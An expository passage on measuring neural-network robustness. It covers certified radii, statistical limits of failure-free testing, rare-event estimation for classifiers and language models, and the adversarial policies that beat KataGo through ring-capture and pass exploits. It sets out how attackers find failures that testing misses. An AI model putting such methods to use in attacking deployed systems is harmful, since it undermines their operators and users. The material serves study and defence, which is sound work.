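A certificate applies to one input. If a network has certificates for 60% of its test images, that figure estimates the share of new images from the same source that could be certified, but each new image is certified only after someone runs the procedure on it. An average certified radius can hide weak inputs, such as the images that Jung and Szyller planted. Certificates from smoothing also have a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average.

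A wrong answer can have a certificate, just as it can have a large margin. Evaluators therefore calculate a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting only the images that are classified correctly and have a large enough certified radius.

A certificate also covers only the chosen norm and radius. Shifting a photograph by one pixel may look trivial, but it changes many values at once, and the Euclidean length of that change can far exceed any certified radius. Attack-based figures likewise apply only to the norm and radius tested. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most harmful combination of attack and strength, the networks did worse than random guessing.

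## Why sampled failure rates do not limit an attacker

In most evaluations, someone runs the system on many ordinary inputs and counts the failures, without an attack or a proof. The count estimates how often failures occur under the test distribution, but it doesn't show whether failures exist elsewhere or how much work it takes to find one. For example, one of Gilmer and colleagues' sphere networks passed 20 million random tests but failed under attack.

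### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a system passes N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)^N. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any q for which that is below 0.05, which leaves

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a classifier passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A failure with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about ten times in a million uses.

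The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 video frames come from only 100 car journeys, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 3%.

The bound applies only to inputs from the distribution that the testers sampled. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most Rq. For users with R = 10, a rate of 3 in 10,000 could rise to at most 3 in 1,000. But an attacker can send the same chosen input every time. If that input had a probability of 10⁻¹² in testing, R is 10¹² and the bound is useless. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker who finds one failure can repeat it and succeed every time.

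A low failure rate does restrict an attacker who can only guess at random. If one input in a million fails, a million random guesses have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker who can tell which inputs come closer to failing needs far fewer guesses.

Two systems with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. Suppose one system fails only when the input contains a particular 30-bit code, which random inputs contain about once in a billion. If the system gives no sign when a guess is partly correct, an attacker needs hundreds of millions of guesses on average. The other system has a flat decision boundary six standard deviations of the noise away from the input. Random noise also crosses that boundary about once in a billion draws, but an attacker who follows the slope of the system's output can cross it in one step.

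### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several methods estimate failure rates far below what ordinary testing can detect. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones. They start from a score s(x), which Zhang and colleagues also use in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. It is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so the classifier fails when s(x) is at least zero. A typical run goes as follows:

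1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and keep the 100 with the highest s.
2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes s below the lowest value among the 100, and choose the other steps so that the copies follow the original noise distribution above that value.
3. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

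If twelve rounds each keep a tenth of the samples and 30% of the last set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1¹² × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻¹³. With 100 small steps per copy in each round, this takes about 1.2 million runs of the classifier. Ordinary sampling would need more than three trillion runs to expect one failure.

Webb and colleagues reproduced the results of exact verifiers on benchmark problems and could also assess networks too large for those verifiers. Their method works well if s rises gradually toward a failure. If a small failing region lies in the middle of a low-scoring area, the surviving copies gather elsewhere and the estimate is usually too low. The procedure also returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen floor, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no failures exist.

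In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in programs that controlled a simulated car or a simulated human body before estimating how often those failures occurred. The finished programs failed too rarely to learn from, so the researchers trained a predictor on the failures of weaker versions from earlier in training. They then tested the finished programs mostly in situations predicted to be dangerous, and weighted each result to correct for testing those situations more often.

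For example, suppose a program fails once in 100,000 situations, and all the failures fall within a known 1% of situations, where the rate is one in 1,000. If half of 10,000 tests come from that 1%, those 5,000 tests produce about five failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 gives about 0.1 failures per 10,000 tests, which is the correct overall rate of one in 100,000. With 10,000 ordinary tests, the chance of seeing no failures would be 90%.

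Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours, compared with days for ordinary testing. The estimate is right on average as long as every situation has some chance of being selected. But if the finished program fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't, the predictor steers testing toward the wrong situations, and most evaluations will miss those failures.

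Language models also produce some outputs too rarely to sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a small model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next on random inputs. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. One family of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected their estimates for the search, much as Uesato and colleagues had done. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare output.

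Searching and extrapolating both beat ordinary sampling, and searching worked better. Searching becomes unreliable when it misses important groups of inputs, while extrapolation depends on rare cases following the same pattern as common ones. Extrapolation could in principle detect a failure that no search can find, but only if the model's internal values on ordinary inputs show some sign of it.

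*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same kind of problem. It also proposes a better way to compare estimates than squared error, which barely penalizes a method for missing a rare failure. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and a method estimates zero, the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁰, although the failure would occur about ten times in a million uses. The paper's scoring rule is designed for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

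Other recent methods fix the input and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a rare output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Because the model builds the text token by token, a method can concentrate on promising beginnings. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift sampling towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare output. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal values, without training a second model, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives.

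The ideal guide for the search would be the exact probability that an unfinished text ends in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this probability can't simply be calculated. Before the first token, it is the number being estimated. It is also hard to learn from examples, because an event of probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary texts. Practical methods therefore use rougher guides, and a poor one can lead the search away from the event. An estimate for a fixed input also doesn't limit an attacker who can change the input.

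Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the most extreme results in a sample. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that the model would show a given unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. In their model of the tail, the share of queries for which −ln p is below s is proportional to a power of s.

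Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the largest probability of a behaviour on any one query is e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion, and the tenth largest is e⁻³⁰. Going from the tenth largest to the largest divides −ln p by 1.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries should divide −ln p for the largest probability by 1.5 again. For the worst of a million queries, −ln p would then be 20/1.5³, or about 5.9, a probability of about 0.3%. The behaviour could therefore occur in use even though testers would almost certainly never see it.

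Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. They assume that the tail keeps its shape and that later queries come from the same source. Attackers have a reason to look for new kinds of queries, which can make the forecasts fail.

### What "nearby" means for board positions and text

So far the decision boundary has been the set of points where two scores tie, and an input could move towards it in arbitrarily small steps. Board positions and sentences change only in discrete steps. There is nothing halfway between a black stone and an empty point, so there may be no position where two scores are exactly equal.

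One can still define a boundary by choosing which inputs count as neighbours, such as boards that differ at one point or texts that differ in one word. The boundary then consists of all pairs of neighbours that get different answers, and the margin is the smallest number of changes that alters the answer. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so at most 722 boards are one change away and 259,920 are two changes away. For a text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, about five million texts are one substitution away and about 12 trillion are two away. A program can check every input one change away, but as more changes are allowed, there are soon too many inputs to check.

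The margin depends on the choice of neighbours. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word. In Go, one stone can decide whether a large group survives. A classifier may therefore be right to change its answer after one edit, so the evaluator has to know the true answer for the altered input, as in the error region definition.

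*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Lan and co-workers that adds two moves to a Go position. The moves hardly change either side's chances of winning, but they make the Go program KataGo play badly when it searches little. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because KataGo also receives the recent moves as input and the altered history implies that it has just chosen a poor one. A position can therefore differ from a real one by only a few stones and still be unreachable in a real game.

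Attackers who follow the rules control only their own moves. What they choose is a strategy, and there is no natural distance between strategies. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore propose three definitions of robustness that don't need one:

- Human robustness: there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill, if asked to take over, would reliably and intentionally do much better than the system.
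- Training-compute robustness: the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a stated share of games, without using more computation per move than the system.
- Inference-compute robustness: how quickly the system's results against an opponent improve when it has more computation for each move.

Training-compute robustness measures how much training compute an attacker needs to find a failure. As with robust accuracy, experiments can give only an upper bound, because someone may discover an attack that needs less compute. Training an opponent to win half of its games against a system can't require more compute than training the system itself, since an identical copy would win half. An attacker who can copy the system's weights can reach that win rate without any training.

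### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture opposing stones by surrounding them, and try to control the most territory. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

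Researchers trained a much weaker program specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker began with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker exploited a detail of the computer rules, under which a player can't count territory that still contains the opponent's stones. It left stones in territory that KataGo evaluated as its own. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with those stones still in place. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still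 affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A new attacker trained the same way against this defended version found a weakness in ordinary play. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the defended version playing without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against it at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

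The attacker wasn't a strong Go player, because human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats people, people beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no single rating scale can predict all three results. A sensible opponent would seldom aim for rings of stones like these, which helps explain why self-play had not removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it before, although many professionals had used KataGo for years.

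Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game.

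Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but clearly different in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels much as breaking the ring did. This links the channels to the weakness but doesn't explain why the network misjudges rings.

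### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of this defence and tested two other defences.

One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The table gives the main results for ring attacks. Its compute column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including all earlier training, with that used to train the version under attack.

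| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, June 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| No defence, June 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
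| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

A different attacker played each version, so the rows don't show that the defence became weaker between 2023 and 2024. The 467% for the transformer is also misleading, because that network had much less training than KataGo and most of the attacker's computation had gone into the original attack. The extra training against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer itself.

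More search makes every defended version harder to beat, but it doesn't make any of them safe. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploits the rule against repeating earlier positions instead of using rings. KataGo helps this attack by needlessly giving up two stones. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo used more search.

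Adversarial training protected KataGo well against attackers it had already met. By the end of each round, it usually won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. But a new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% as much computation. At 4,096 visits the same attacker won only 4%, so the defence made attacks harder. It also appears to have weakened KataGo's normal play, since the undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

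The successive attacks look almost alike to a person. They differ mainly in the shape and size of the ring and of the stones inside it, and an amateur can block them all by capturing the inner stones in time. KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about these experiments, KataGo's developer notes that even the odder-looking later attacks were attacks on rings, and advises against reading much into which variant one attacker finds.

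The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that reason as it does. They also think defences could be improved. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would let KataGo learn from many more. Wang and colleagues likewise thought that enough adversarial training might make further attacks require too much computation.

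### Newer evidence from Go and other games

Go programs still have trouble with rings, according to *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results against trained attackers, and greater average strength did not protect earlier versions.

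In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the deciding game as a calm contest for territory in which Shin avoided fights. Shin won by playing good Go and needed a head start, whereas the expert who used the ring attack could give KataGo a head start of nine stones. The conditions differed, but the contrast gives a rough idea of how far a program's worst case can be from its normal strength.

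Ke Jie, a Chinese Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, has described a similar weakness. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he says people can beat the best programs with chaotic, deliberately poor moves, even when they start nine stones behind. This fits the earlier experiments, but the news report gives no game records or win rates.

The same gap appears outside board games. In Overcooked, two players cooperate to prepare meals. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that one program scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. A partner in a cooperative game could lower the score just by refusing to work, so the researchers used a training method designed to exclude this.

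*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compares programs that play a card game. Two programs were closely matched against each other, but their win rates differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Playing 1,000 games estimates a win rate only to within about three points, so the researchers played far more to measure small differences in ordinary strength. They trained only one exploiting opponent for each program, so it is unclear how much of the 28-point gap was due to chance in training.
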